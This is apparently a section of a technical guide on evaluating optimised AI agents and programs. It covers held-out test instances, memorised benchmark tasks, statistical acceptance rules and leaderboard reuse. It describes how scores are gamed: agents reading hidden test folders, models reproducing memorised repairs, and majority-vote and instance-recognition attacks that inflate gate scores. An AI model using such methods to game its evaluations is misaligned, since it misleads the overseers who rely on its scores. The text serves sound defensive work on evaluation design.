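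Organisers should therefore publish the rules and keep the cases private. EvoTrias follows this principle, publishing the objective, the constraints, the meaning of each measurement and the time limits. Organisers could also publish the scoring function and some sample signals, keeping only the seeds and data of the real cases on the scoring service. Ai and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Their exposed runs revealed both the scoring code and the cases, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gains.

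Publishing the scoring code also makes tricks such as copying the last sample easier to find. But a long search can find the same tricks from scores alone, so it is better to correct the scoring rule than to keep the code secret.

### AMD's held-out kernel shapes

AMD uses a similar division in a benchmark for coding agents that write and improve GPU kernels. In *AgentKernelArena*, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain that each of the 196 tasks has its own workspace with a complete copy of the task's files, including the visible tests. In their example of a normalisation task, the test script lists five array shapes, from 32 × 128 to 512 × 4,096, and the largest permitted error. The agent can read all of this, but AMD's framework makes the final measurements.

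To create the hidden settings, a coding agent reads each task's original kernel and tests, then writes eight new settings. These include prime dimensions such as 37 and 4,003, very lopsided arrays such as 1 × 65,536, and shapes from real language-model workloads. AMD publishes the script that produces the settings, but not the settings used in the benchmark.

AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) documents the procedure:

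1. The script writes the hidden shapes to a folder that Git, the version-control software, ignores. Nobody can then upload them by accident with the rest of the code.
2. The agents optimise their kernels. Ordinary benchmark runs do not start the hidden test.
3. After a run ends, someone starts the test by hand. It makes one copy of the task with the original kernel and another with the optimised kernel, and inserts the same hidden shapes into both.
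4. The test records whether each version passes. A failure counts as a regression only if the original passes and the optimised version does not.

Younesian and colleagues tested eight combinations of agent and model. They measured how often the optimised version of a task passed on the hidden shapes, counting only tasks whose original version had passed. The rate was 91 to 100 per cent when the agent had started from an existing kernel, and 60 to 90 per cent when it had written a new kernel from a description in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The researchers attribute the lower rate to assumptions about array dimensions that the agents had built into the new kernels.

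Ignoring a folder in Git keeps it out of the public repository, but does not hide it from an agent on the same machine. AMD's documented command creates the folder inside the local copy of the repository, and the agents have full command-line access in their workspaces. It is therefore safer to generate the shapes after the run, which the procedure allows, or to store them on another machine. The published script also shows what kinds of shape to expect, but this does no harm if an agent responds by writing a kernel that handles them all well.

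### When the model has already seen the tasks

None of these precautions helps if the hidden instances were in the language model's training data. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 repair tasks come from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives the model a resolved bug report and the code from before the repair, and the model has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. But the original repairs and their tests are public in the projects' repositories, which many model developers use as training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

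OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that looked for traces of this. GPT-5 received each task with its original repair and questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, and it could adapt its prompts to their answers. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers of the change.

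The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many each model remembered or how much this raised its score. Remembering a task helps more when its tests are flawed. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as the name of a particular function. A model can hardly work out such a name, but it may remember it. On one task from Django, a web framework, GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

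About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84 per cent. A score well above that would suggest that the model had memorised or guessed details that the descriptions leave out.

Dividing such a benchmark into visible and hidden tasks does not solve the problem. The audit used varied prompts to draw out what the models remembered, and an optimiser that tunes an agent's prompts could find similar wording by chance. Because the model may have memorised some of the hidden tasks too, the gain would also appear there and look like transfer, although the agent had not become better at repairing software. Detecting this requires tasks that the model has never seen.

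OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and canary strings, distinctive marker texts that let developers filter files out of training data. These measures protect only the benchmark's own files, so they would not have removed Django's source code or release notes from the training data. Privately written tasks avoid that problem as long as they stay private. Tasks newer than the model also work if the underlying repair is newer too and the agent cannot search the web for it. These newer tasks remain useful only until a developer trains a new model on more recent data.

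Replacing an old set does not guarantee better tasks. OpenAI first advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorised tasks, and no case of a model reproducing a complete repair word for word. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken, some because their tests again required details that the tasks did not state. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

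## Deciding whether to accept an improvement

Even when the gate instances are hidden from the optimiser, someone must decide how much better than the incumbent a candidate must score on them to replace it. Raising the required margin means accepting fewer useless changes but rejecting more real improvements. How often both errors happen depends largely on how precisely the gate measures the difference between the candidate and the incumbent.

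### How many instances, and how many runs of each

A mean score contains two kinds of luck. Instances differ in difficulty, so a set can be easy by chance. Many systems also give different results when they run twice on the same instance, because they use random numbers or a language model that samples its words. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of a system's true average score from one instance to the next, and σ_w the standard deviation between runs on a single instance. If the system runs R times on each of N randomly drawn instances, the variance of its mean score is

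σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N · R).

The square root of this is the standard error. More runs per instance reduce only the second term.

Suppose that both standard deviations are 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that there is time for 200 runs:

| Instances | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.07 |

With only 20 instances, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 0.067.

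Mauro Birattari showed in 2004 that a given number of runs gives the most precise estimate when each run uses a different instance. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, point out that this assumes an unlimited supply of instances. They prove that, for a fixed set, the runs should be spread as evenly as possible, so that the numbers of runs on any two instances differ by at most one. If instance i gets nᵢ of the N runs, the between-instance variance contributes to the variance of the estimate with weight (n₁² + n₂² + …) / N². For 20 runs on ten instances, this weight is 0.10 if every instance gets two runs and 0.33 if one instance gets eleven and the others get one each.

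Birattari's result is about the average over a family, and says nothing about how to find out whether a system is reliable on one particular instance. It also counts only runs, as if a new instance cost nothing. Writing and checking a new terminal task can take far longer than running an agent on an old one. If preparing an instance costs as much as c runs, the formula above gives the best number of runs per instance as

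R = (σ_w / σ_b) · √c.

With equal standard deviations and a preparation cost of nine runs, that is three runs of each.

A fixed number of runs, such as 15, is a poor rule because some systems vary much more than others. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration* (2022) reports that, for search algorithms on standard mathematical functions, averages of 15 or 25 results drawn from a pool of 200 were often poor estimates of the pool's average. In some tuning tasks, the chosen configurations performed significantly differently from the one that 200 verification runs identified as best. It is therefore worth running the incumbent several times on a few dozen instances before the search, to estimate both standard deviations.

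### Comparing two systems on the same instances

An acceptance decision needs only the difference between two systems. If both run on the same instances, the luck they share largely cancels out. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the true difference between the systems from one instance to the next. If the run-to-run noise is independent and equally large in both, the variance of the mean difference is

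σ_d² / N + 2σ_w² / (N · R).

Pairing helps most when instances are scarce. Suppose σ_d is 0.1 in the example above. With 20 instances and ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 if both systems are tested on the same instances, and 0.10 if each has its own. With 200 instances and one run of each, pairing lowers the standard error only from 0.04 to 0.03.

*ParamILS* (2014) describes a program that tunes the settings of other programs. The program compares settings on a common list of instances and random seeds, and repeats an instance only when it needs more runs than there are instances. Fixing the seeds helps only if the tester controls the source of randomness, which testers usually can't do with a language model that runs on a provider's servers.

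For tasks that a system either passes or fails, the paired comparison comes down to counting. Suppose that the incumbent passes 60 of 100 gate tasks and the candidate passes 67, having gained 12 tasks and lost 5. The other 83 tasks say nothing about which system is better. If there is no real difference, each of the 17 changed tasks was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 12 gains is then

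(6188 + 2380 + 680 + 136 + 17 + 1) / 2¹⁷ = 9402 / 131072 ≈ 0.07,

where the numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 12, 13, and so on up to 17 gains. This is the exact version of McNemar's test. It is one-sided here because only a gain leads to acceptance. Many papers report the two-sided value, which is twice as large.

Anyone with only the two totals would have to treat them as independent samples. The 7-point difference would then have a standard error of 6.8 points, and the probability would be about 0.15. The result for every task is worth saving, because gains and losses can't be recovered from the totals alone.

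### Forty candidates that change nothing

The chance that the candidate is useless also depends on how many useless candidates the search tries, so a probability of 0.07 does not mean that this chance is 7 per cent.

Suppose that the search tries 40 candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent. Under "keep if better", nearly half pass, and the rest tie or score lower. Under a test with a 5 per cent threshold, at most two pass on average. But if their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes can still be as high as

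1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates, called a Bonferroni correction, brings this chance below 5 per cent. The threshold is then 0.00125, so a candidate that changes 17 results has to gain at least 15 and lose no more than 2.

Useful candidates have to pass the same rule. The next table compares five rules on 100 gate tasks, using invented candidates that each change 17 per cent of the results on average. A useless candidate gains and loses tasks equally often. A useful one gains 11 per cent of tasks and loses 6 per cent, for a true improvement of 5 percentage points. A harmful one gains 6 per cent and loses 11 per cent.

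| Rule | Accepted out of 40 useless candidates | Chance of accepting a useful one | Chance of accepting a harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regression: score at least as high | 22 | 91% | 14% |
| Any gain | 18 | 86% | 9% |
| Gain of at least 2 points | 14 | 80% | 6% |
| Gain of at least 5 points | 5 | 55% | 1% |
| Exact test at 5 per cent | 1 | 26% | under 1% |

(The test accepts fewer than two useless candidates because results come in whole tasks, so the threshold usually falls between two possible outcomes.)

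### What each rule gets wrong

The "no regression" and "any gain" rules differ only in how they treat ties. Ties are fairly rare on 100 tasks but common on a small gate set. A useless candidate that changes four results has a 38 per cent chance of gaining two and losing two. It passes the "no regression" rule 69 per cent of the time and the "any gain" rule 31 per cent. Accepting ties lets a search move between versions that look equally good, which may help it get past a dead end, but it also lets useless text and code build up in the incumbent.

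A minimum margin rejects more of the lucky candidates, but its strictness depends on the size of the gate set. A useless candidate is far more likely to gain two points by chance on a set of 100 tasks, where that means two tasks, than on a set of 1,000, where it means twenty. A significance test adjusts for the size of the set and the number of changed results. It usually errs by rejecting real gains, as the last row of the table shows, but with a very large gate set it accepts gains too small to matter. Combining the two rules avoids that problem, for example by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above the smallest gain worth having.

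A per-task rule guards against losses that an average hides, by rejecting any candidate that fails a task the incumbent passes. This suits programs that always give the same output and tasks that must never break, but it fails badly when results vary between runs. If the incumbent passed 60 tasks and would pass each of them again with a probability of 95 per cent, an identical copy passes all 60 with a probability of

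0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

So the rule would reject an unchanged system 19 times out of 20. It becomes workable with a short list of critical tasks and several runs of each.

The remaining rule limits the generalisation gap. *MEGA* (Lee, Lee and Yoo, 2026) describes a commercial system that improves AI agents and uses such a limit. The system works in periods, and all versions within a period run on the same sample of visible instances. If the gap is too large at the end of a period, the optimiser may change only prompts in the next one. Lee and colleagues consider code changes more likely to fit the visible data.

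A gap limit is a poor condition for acceptance. It can reject a candidate that gains 15 points on the visible instances and 8 on the gate instances, because the gap widens by 7 points, even though the candidate is better. It also accepts a candidate that changes nothing. The gap is more useful as a warning that the optimiser has started to fit the visible instances, which is how MEGA uses it.

### RSEA: a gate that can return the original agent

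Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, test a rule that treats the working version and the best version differently. Their system, RSEA, leaves the language model unchanged and evolves notes that go into its prompt. The notes contain a general strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the visible tasks with its current notes.
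2. The same language model reads a sample of successful and failed attempts and rewrites the notes.
3. The agent attempts the gate tasks with the new notes. If it scores at least as well as with the current ones, the new notes become the working version.
4. The new notes also become the best version, but only if they score strictly higher than every version before them.

The first "best version" is an empty set of notes, so RSEA starts with the standard ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting. If no rewrite beats this version on the gate tasks, RSEA returns the plain agent. Only the best version runs on the final test tasks.

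The researchers compared RSEA with ReAct and with other ways of adding text to the prompt. Within each benchmark, all methods used the same model. This was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for ALFWorld and a 30-billion-parameter one for the other benchmarks. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text world, GAIA has questions that require web search and tools, τ-bench has customer requests to a shop, and WebShop has purchases in a simulated online store. WebShop scores range from 0 to 1, and the other scores are percentages.

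| Method | Check on gate tasks | ALFWorld | GAIA | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no notes) | Not needed | 64.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 0.429 |
| RSEA | Strict improvement | 69.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 0.437 |
| ACE | Keeps the best, allows ties | 66.9 | – | 40.0 | 0.453 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | None | 65.4 | – | 51.7 | 0.460 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | None | 70.7 | – | 36.7 | 0.136 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites one sheet of advice as it works through the tasks, without a gate. It had the highest single-attempt score on ALFWorld but scored only 0.14 on WebShop, where ReAct, the agent without notes, scored 0.429. Every set of notes that RSEA wrote for WebShop lowered the gate score, so the gate rejected them all and RSEA returned the agent without notes. The difference between RSEA's score of 0.437 and ReAct's is therefore noise.

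The WebShop results are the best evidence for the gate, because there the rule rejected changes that did measurable harm. The comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet is less direct, since the two methods also write their notes differently. Omitting the gate risks severe failure but does not always cause it. Agent Workflow Memory, like Dynamic Cheatsheet, has no gate, and it got the best results on both τ-bench and WebShop.

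Nguyen and colleagues also tested RSEA itself on ALFWorld without its gate, selecting notes by their score on the visible tasks. The selected notes scored 100 per cent on those tasks and 66.7 per cent on the test tasks. The researchers call this severe overfitting, which is a fair description of the visible score. But RSEA with its gate scored only 67.3 per cent on the same test, and the plain agent scored 63.6 per cent. The gate hardly improved the agent, though it made the reported score much more accurate.

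They call the strict rule "monotone-safe", meaning that the result is never worse than the original agent. This holds for the measured score on the gate tasks, but they acknowledge that it may not hold on new tasks when the gate set is small. On ALFWorld, there were only 30 visible and gate tasks in total. On τ-bench, the gate score rose by 16 points during the search, from 20 to 36 per cent, but the final test score was 40.0 per cent, against 41.7 for the plain agent. With 60 test tasks, a true gain of a few points remains possible, but one of 16 points is unlikely.

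### Regimes: how "no regression" wears away a gain

In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) applied a weaker rule and recorded every decision. The task was LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered the questions and wrote the repairs. Some repairs changed how the system selected old messages for the prompt, and others added instructions for using those messages.

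Each run had 50 visible and 100 gate questions. A repair had to reduce the type of failure it was written for, without lowering overall accuracy on the visible questions. It then went to the gate questions and replaced the incumbent if accuracy there did not fall. Nakajima repeated the whole process on five random splits of the benchmark:

| Split | Gained | Lost | Net change | Two-sided probability | Accepted repairs |
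|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 5 | 11 | 1 | +10 points | 0.006 | 4 |
| Seed 7 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Seed 11 | 8 | 2 | +6 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Seed 23 | 7 | 2 | +5 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Seed 101 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.00 | 6 |

The results all have the same direction, but only the one for seed 5 remains significant after correcting for five tests. The splits also overlap, because they all come from the same 500 questions. These are gate scores, so selection has probably inflated them somewhat.

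By the paper's counts, most of the rejected repairs failed on the visible questions, although according to the abstract the gate rejected many overfitted repairs, including nearly all those that changed message selection. Of 44 repairs, one failed a static code check, 27 failed on the visible questions, two failed on the gate questions and the other 14 became part of the system. Of the 13 repairs to message selection, nine failed on the visible questions and two at the gate. Some of these rejected repairs lowered accuracy on questions that span several conversations by up to 46 points. A test on visible instances can evidently remove most bad candidates, which avoids using the gate instances unnecessarily.

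Fourteen of the 16 repairs passed the gate, but this does not show that all 14 were good. The run with seed 101 accepted five repairs to the instructions and one to message selection. Here are the gains and losses that Nakajima reports for each repair to the instructions, next to those from the best run. The one-sided probabilities, calculated from these counts, show whether each repair would have passed a significance test.

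| Accepted repair | Seed 5: gained–lost | Probability | Seed 101: gained–lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–0 | 0.004 | 7–6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6–1 | 0.06 | 9–2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 9–1 | 0.01 | 13–4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 11–1 | 0.003 | 5–5 | 0.62 |
| 5 | – | – | 7–6 | 0.50 |

A 5 per cent test would have rejected the three repairs in the weak run that look like coin tosses. It would also have rejected one repair in the good run, at 6–1. (In reality a different decision early on would have changed all the later candidates.)

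Nakajima describes each pair of numbers as a comparison with the previous version of the system. But in the weak run the five net changes add up to 18 points, while the finished system was only 1 point better than the original. His explanation is that later repairs reworked the same questions, and that each comparison used fresh and slightly noisy evaluations. A simpler explanation may be that each repair was compared with the original system, since in both runs the last repair has exactly the same gains and losses as the finished system has against the original. In that case, the fourth repair in the weak run passed although it lost the system's entire 9-point lead. Whatever happened, a gate should compare each candidate with the current version and log which version it used.

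To prevent such drift, Nakajima proposes a minimum gain of about 2 points and a rule that stops the search when repairs no longer bring gains above the noise. He expects the weak run would then have stopped at its peak of 9 points. He did not test this, and the first repair in that run gained only 1 point, so the search would have rejected it and continued differently. A margin of 2 points is also small for 100 questions. Nakajima estimates that accuracy varies by 2 to 4 points between evaluations of the same system, even with the model's random sampling switched off.

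In an earlier run, a system gained 18 points on the visible questions and 4 on the gate questions. The "no regression" rule accepted the system and so kept the 4-point gain, if that gain was real. A limit on the generalisation gap would probably have rejected it.

In the run with seed 7, both lost questions had a clear cause. The accepted repair included an instruction to use the most recent value for questions about updated knowledge. The benchmark puts "How many times have I worn my new black Converse?" in that category, but answering it means counting occasions. A strict per-task rule would have discarded the repair and its ten gains. The failures suggest a narrower instruction, but once the optimiser uses that information, those gate questions become visible instances.

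### Greedy acceptance and the three-way protocol

Always taking the better version, known as greedy search, can get stuck at a version that no small change improves. Simulated annealing is a classical remedy. It accepts every gain, and it accepts a loss of size L with probability

exp(−L / T),

where the "temperature" T falls during the search, so that losses become less and less acceptable. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, asked whether this still helps when a language model proposes the changes instead of a random process.

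In the study, the agent that proposes changes, Claude Opus 4.6, sees diagnostics only from training data or from cross-validation, in which parts of the training data are held out in turn for testing. A second agent decides whether to accept each change, using either validation data, which serve as gate instances, or cross-validation scores. The test data serve as the final hidden instances. In preliminary experiments, decisions depended on test scores. Li reports that this gave simulated annealing an artificial advantage because its additional rounds provided more chances to select changes that scored well on the test data.

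One of the four tasks was to write simple rules that classify breast tumours as malignant or benign, with 341 training, 114 validation and 114 test samples. Annealing began at T = 0.054. One more misclassified validation sample is a loss of 1/114, so the search accepted such a loss with a probability of

exp(−0.0088 / 0.054) ≈ 0.85.

Averaged over three runs each, greedy search reached a test accuracy of 95.9 per cent in 3.3 rounds, and annealing reached 94.1 per cent in 6.7 rounds. When tuning a standard prediction program on census data, the two methods scored almost the same (0.9314 and 0.9313, where 1 is perfect), but annealing needed 28 evaluations while greedy search needed 13.

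Greedy search clearly needed less computation, but it is less certain that it also gave better classifiers. The difference of 1.8 points on the tumour task amounts to about two test samples, and its standard error is about 1.1 points, given the spread between runs that Li reports. Li also warns that three runs are too few to detect differences below about half a point.

One of the tumour runs shows the benefit of separate validation data. The agent reduced its rules from 11 to 9, and training accuracy fell from 100 to 98.2 per cent. Validation accuracy rose from 95.6 to 97.4 per cent, so the simpler version replaced the old one. A search that decided on training accuracy would have rejected it. But the gain was only two validation samples, too few on their own to show that the simpler rules were better.

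The "any gain" rule did little damage in this study because the searches were short and the proposals were good. Each run on the image-classifier tuning task lasted three to five rounds. Two of the three runs ended with identical settings and improved test accuracy from 84.5 to 85.8 per cent. The third accepted one change that left validation accuracy at 85.3 per cent, unchanged to one decimal place, and its test accuracy ended at 84.1 per cent. A search that tries hundreds of proposals would have many more chances to make this kind of error. The results therefore support greedy acceptance over annealing, but they don't show that every small gain on the gate instances is worth keeping.

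### Real gains that strict rules discard

People who run searches may object that progress often consists of many small steps, which a strict rule would reject one by one. The arithmetic is on their side. In the comparison of rules above, the significance test missed about three out of four candidates that were truly 5 points better. To detect a true gain of δ four times out of five at a one-sided threshold of 5 per cent, the gate needs about

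N ≈ 6.2 · q / δ²

instances, where q is the share of results that the candidate changes. With q at 17 per cent, that is about 420 instances for a gain of 5 points and 2,600 for a gain of 2 points.

Li's experiment on classifying the sentiment of sentences suggests that small improvements can be real. The first round of tuning added about 4 points of validation accuracy, and the second added only 0.3 to 0.5 points, or three to five sentences out of 1,000. The second gain was too small to pass any test in a single run, but all three runs independently moved to the same kind of setting, and so did Optuna, a conventional tuning program. That agreement is better evidence than any individual gain, although the three runs used the same model and so shared its biases.

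How strict the rule should be depends on what the optimiser usually proposes. Suppose that the true effects of its candidates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that the measurement adds noise with standard deviation e. After a measured gain of g, the best estimate of the true effect is

(s² · g + e² · μ) / (s² + e²).

This is positive only if g is greater than −μ · e² / s². If candidates neither help nor harm on average, μ is zero and "any gain" is the right rule, provided a useless change has no downside. But if they lose 2 points on average, with s = 3 and e = 4, a candidate needs a measured gain of more than about 3.6 points before it is more likely to help than to harm.

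Many optimisers are probably closer to the second case. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, at most 39 per cent of the later prompt rewrites improved on their incumbent. If 4 of 40 candidates are useful and 36 are useless, the rates from the table imply that the "any gain" rule accepts three or four useful candidates and 16 useless ones. The 5 per cent test accepts about one useful candidate and one useless one. Useless changes also make a prompt longer and slower to process, or a program harder to maintain.

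Small gains can be kept without lowering the standard for acceptance. Several promising changes can be tested together, because four changes worth 2 points each may add up to 8 points, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. If the bundle passes, removing one change at a time can show whether any of them is harmful. RSEA can also preserve small gains because it keeps the working version separate from the best version, so later rewrites can build on a version that has not yet been shown to be better.

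A borderline candidate, such as the one with 12 gains and 5 losses, can also run on a second batch of fresh gate instances. The rule for combining the batches must be set before anyone sees the first result. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) criticises procedures that enlarge the sample and test again until an effect appears, without adequately correcting for the repeated tests. A useless candidate that needs to pass only one of up to five separate batches, each at a 5 per cent threshold, has up to a 23 per cent chance of being accepted. If it has to pass both of two batches, the chance is at most 0.25 per cent.

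## Using the same held-out instances many times

Each time a gate accepts or rejects a candidate, it gives the optimiser a very small amount of information about the gate instances, even if the optimiser has no direct access to them. Over a long search this information adds up, and the winning program can fit the gate instances as well as the visible ones.

### Learning from yes and no

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how this works. In a small invented version, the gate consists of 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin tosses, so no program can truly do better than 50 per cent. An optimiser submits 100 lists of random answers, and the gate accepts every list that gets at least half of them right. About 54 lists pass, with an average score of 53.7 per cent, because the gate has removed the unlucky ones. The optimiser then answers each question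 by a majority vote of the accepted lists. Their small advantages add up, so the combined list scores about 70 per cent on the gate, though it would still score 50 per cent on new questions.

An analyst can also overfit the held-out set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their analyst has 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets but 50 per cent on fresh records. The analyst checked the attributes against the held-out set as a precaution, but selecting them this way fitted the classifier to that set.

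### A limit on what k answers can reveal

Gallego's bound on this damage depends only on how much feedback the optimiser receives. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and let N be the number of gate instances, drawn independently from the family. The derivation has three steps.

1. Take one program that somebody fixed before drawing the instances. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, its measured score exceeds its true score by more than r with a probability of at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).
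2. Count the programs that the search could submit. Its first candidate depends on no answers. Its second depends on one yes or no, so there are two possibilities, and for the third there are four. With k answers, this makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 possible candidates, plus the starting program. Gallego's proof uses the looser count 2ᵏ⁺¹.
3. Add up the failure probabilities of all these programs and set the total equal to β, the risk one is willing to take: 2ᵏ⁺¹ · exp(−2Nr²/B²) = β.

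Solving for r gives

r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's true score is more than r below its measured score. This bound holds for any optimiser, because the possible answers determine the full list of programs before anyone draws the instances. If the optimiser makes random choices, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

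Gallego works this out for a kernel search with ten rounds and three visible configurations, which the search reuses in every round just as other searches reuse a gate. If the optimiser received only one bit per round, then with β = 0.05 the margin would be

r = B · √( (11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6 ) ≈ 1.33 B.

This margin is useless, since no score can be wrong by more than B. Reducing it to 0.1 B takes about 530 configurations. The real search returned three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, a total of 1,920 bits, which raises the margin to 14.9 B and the number of configurations needed for a 0.1 B margin to about 67,000. The three configurations were also a fixed choice rather than drawn at random, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

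For a margin of 0.1 B, a single test of a finished program needs about 150 instances, and each additional yes-or-no answer adds about 35. With 100 gate tasks and 40 decisions, the margin on a pass rate is 40 percentage points. For 40 programs fixed in advance it would be 18, and the difference arises because later candidates depend on earlier answers when the decisions are made in sequence.

A gate that seldom accepts a candidate reveals less about the held-out instances. If a search stops after its third acceptance or its fortieth candidate, whichever comes first, only 10,701 different programs are possible instead of about a trillion, and the margin falls from 40 points to 25. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes or no and limits how often it may give one of those answers.

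### When the worst case is possible

Gallego also proves that an optimiser can inflate a score at the rate in the bound, provided that its programs can recognise instances. Suppose that a packing family contains lists from m customers in equal proportions. A program can tell which customer a list comes from, and it can do better or worse than a plain program by an amount σ on any customer's lists. A random gate set will contain a few more lists from some customers than from others, and the optimiser can find out which:

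1. It puts the customers into pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one customer's lists and worse on the other's, and asks whether this program beats the plain one. The answer shows which customer has more lists in the gate.
3. After m/2 answers, it builds a program that favours the more frequent customer of every pair.

The true score has not changed, because all customers are equally common in the family. But if m is at most N/4, the gate score rises on average by at least

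(σ/8) · √(m/N).

With 48 lists, 12 customers and σ equal to half the score range, six answers guarantee at least 3 points of inflation on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulation produced about 14. Since the number of answers is k = m/2, the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/N), as in the upper bound. Therefore, no proof could improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

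Gallego overstates this result by describing it as a proof that gaming is inevitable. The theorem shows only that a purpose-built optimiser can inflate its score. The evidence about language models comes instead from the kernels, many of which contain branches of the required kind. The construction also compares every program with the same plain program, whereas the incumbent changes in a real search.

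Recognising instances becomes unprofitable when the settings are too varied. If no setting has a probability above p, and a program names at most L settings in its code, the average inflation is at most

2σL · √(p/N).

With 2,048 instances and a program that has 128 named settings, the inflation is at most 0.018σ if list lengths come from 100,000 equally likely values. If only 128 settings are possible, the attack gains at least 0.031σ, and it gained about 0.14σ in simulation.

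This protection works only against programs that treat individual values specially. A program can instead treat all lists shorter than 5,000 items differently from longer ones, and lists within such a range are common however many lengths are possible. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, an attack based on ranges inflated the score nearly 50 times as much as one based on single values.

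### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for public leaderboards, where competitors submit entries again and again. It reports a new best score only if the entry beats the last reported one by more than a fixed step η, and it rounds what it reports to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This invented sequence uses a step of 2 points:

| Candidate | Score on the gate | Score to beat | Reported best |
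|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60.0 | – | 60 |
| 1 | 61.3 | 62 | 60 |
| 2 | 62.7 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 63.8 | 64 | 62 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 64 | 62 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 64 | 66 |
| 6 | 67.4 | 68 | 66 |
| 7 | 68.3 | 68 | 68 |

Candidate 3 scored higher than candidate 2, but the optimiser can't distinguish candidate 3's result from that of candidate 4, which was worse than the incumbent. Rounding makes candidate 5's reported result slightly better than its actual result.

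The method works because the reported score can't rise very often. On a scale from 0 to 1 there is room for only about 1/η steps, so a short message can describe everything the optimiser has learned: when the score rose, and to what value. By the same counting as before, the reported best after k entries on n instances differs from the best true score so far by more than ε + η with a probability of at most

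exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · log(4k/η) + 1 ).

With a well-chosen step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With exact scores, the majority-vote attack can produce an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of entries. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k / n).

The advantage appears only in very long searches. With ε and η both 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 7,400 instances for 100 entries and 11,400 for 10,000. With a margin of 0.1, a gate that answers every entry with yes or no needs about 3,650 instances for 100 entries but about 347,000 for 10,000. Neither guarantee is useful for a gate of 100 tasks.

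Since a good step is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. A new entry has to beat the best previous entry by one standard error of their paired difference. They tested this version against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Its reported score stayed within the range expected from chance, while a leaderboard with Kaggle's usual exact scores became badly biased. They also replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary contest.

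Several searches that use one gate should share a single Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if each of M accounts has its own Ladder, the number of instances needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Ten parallel runs that later pool their best programs are like ten accounts with one owner, so giving each run its own Ladder would increase the number of instances needed in the same way.

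### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, lets the optimiser check whether a visible score holds up. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the visible instances and on the gate instances.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the visible score. The optimiser learns only that the score was about right.
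3. If they differ by more, it returns the gate score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

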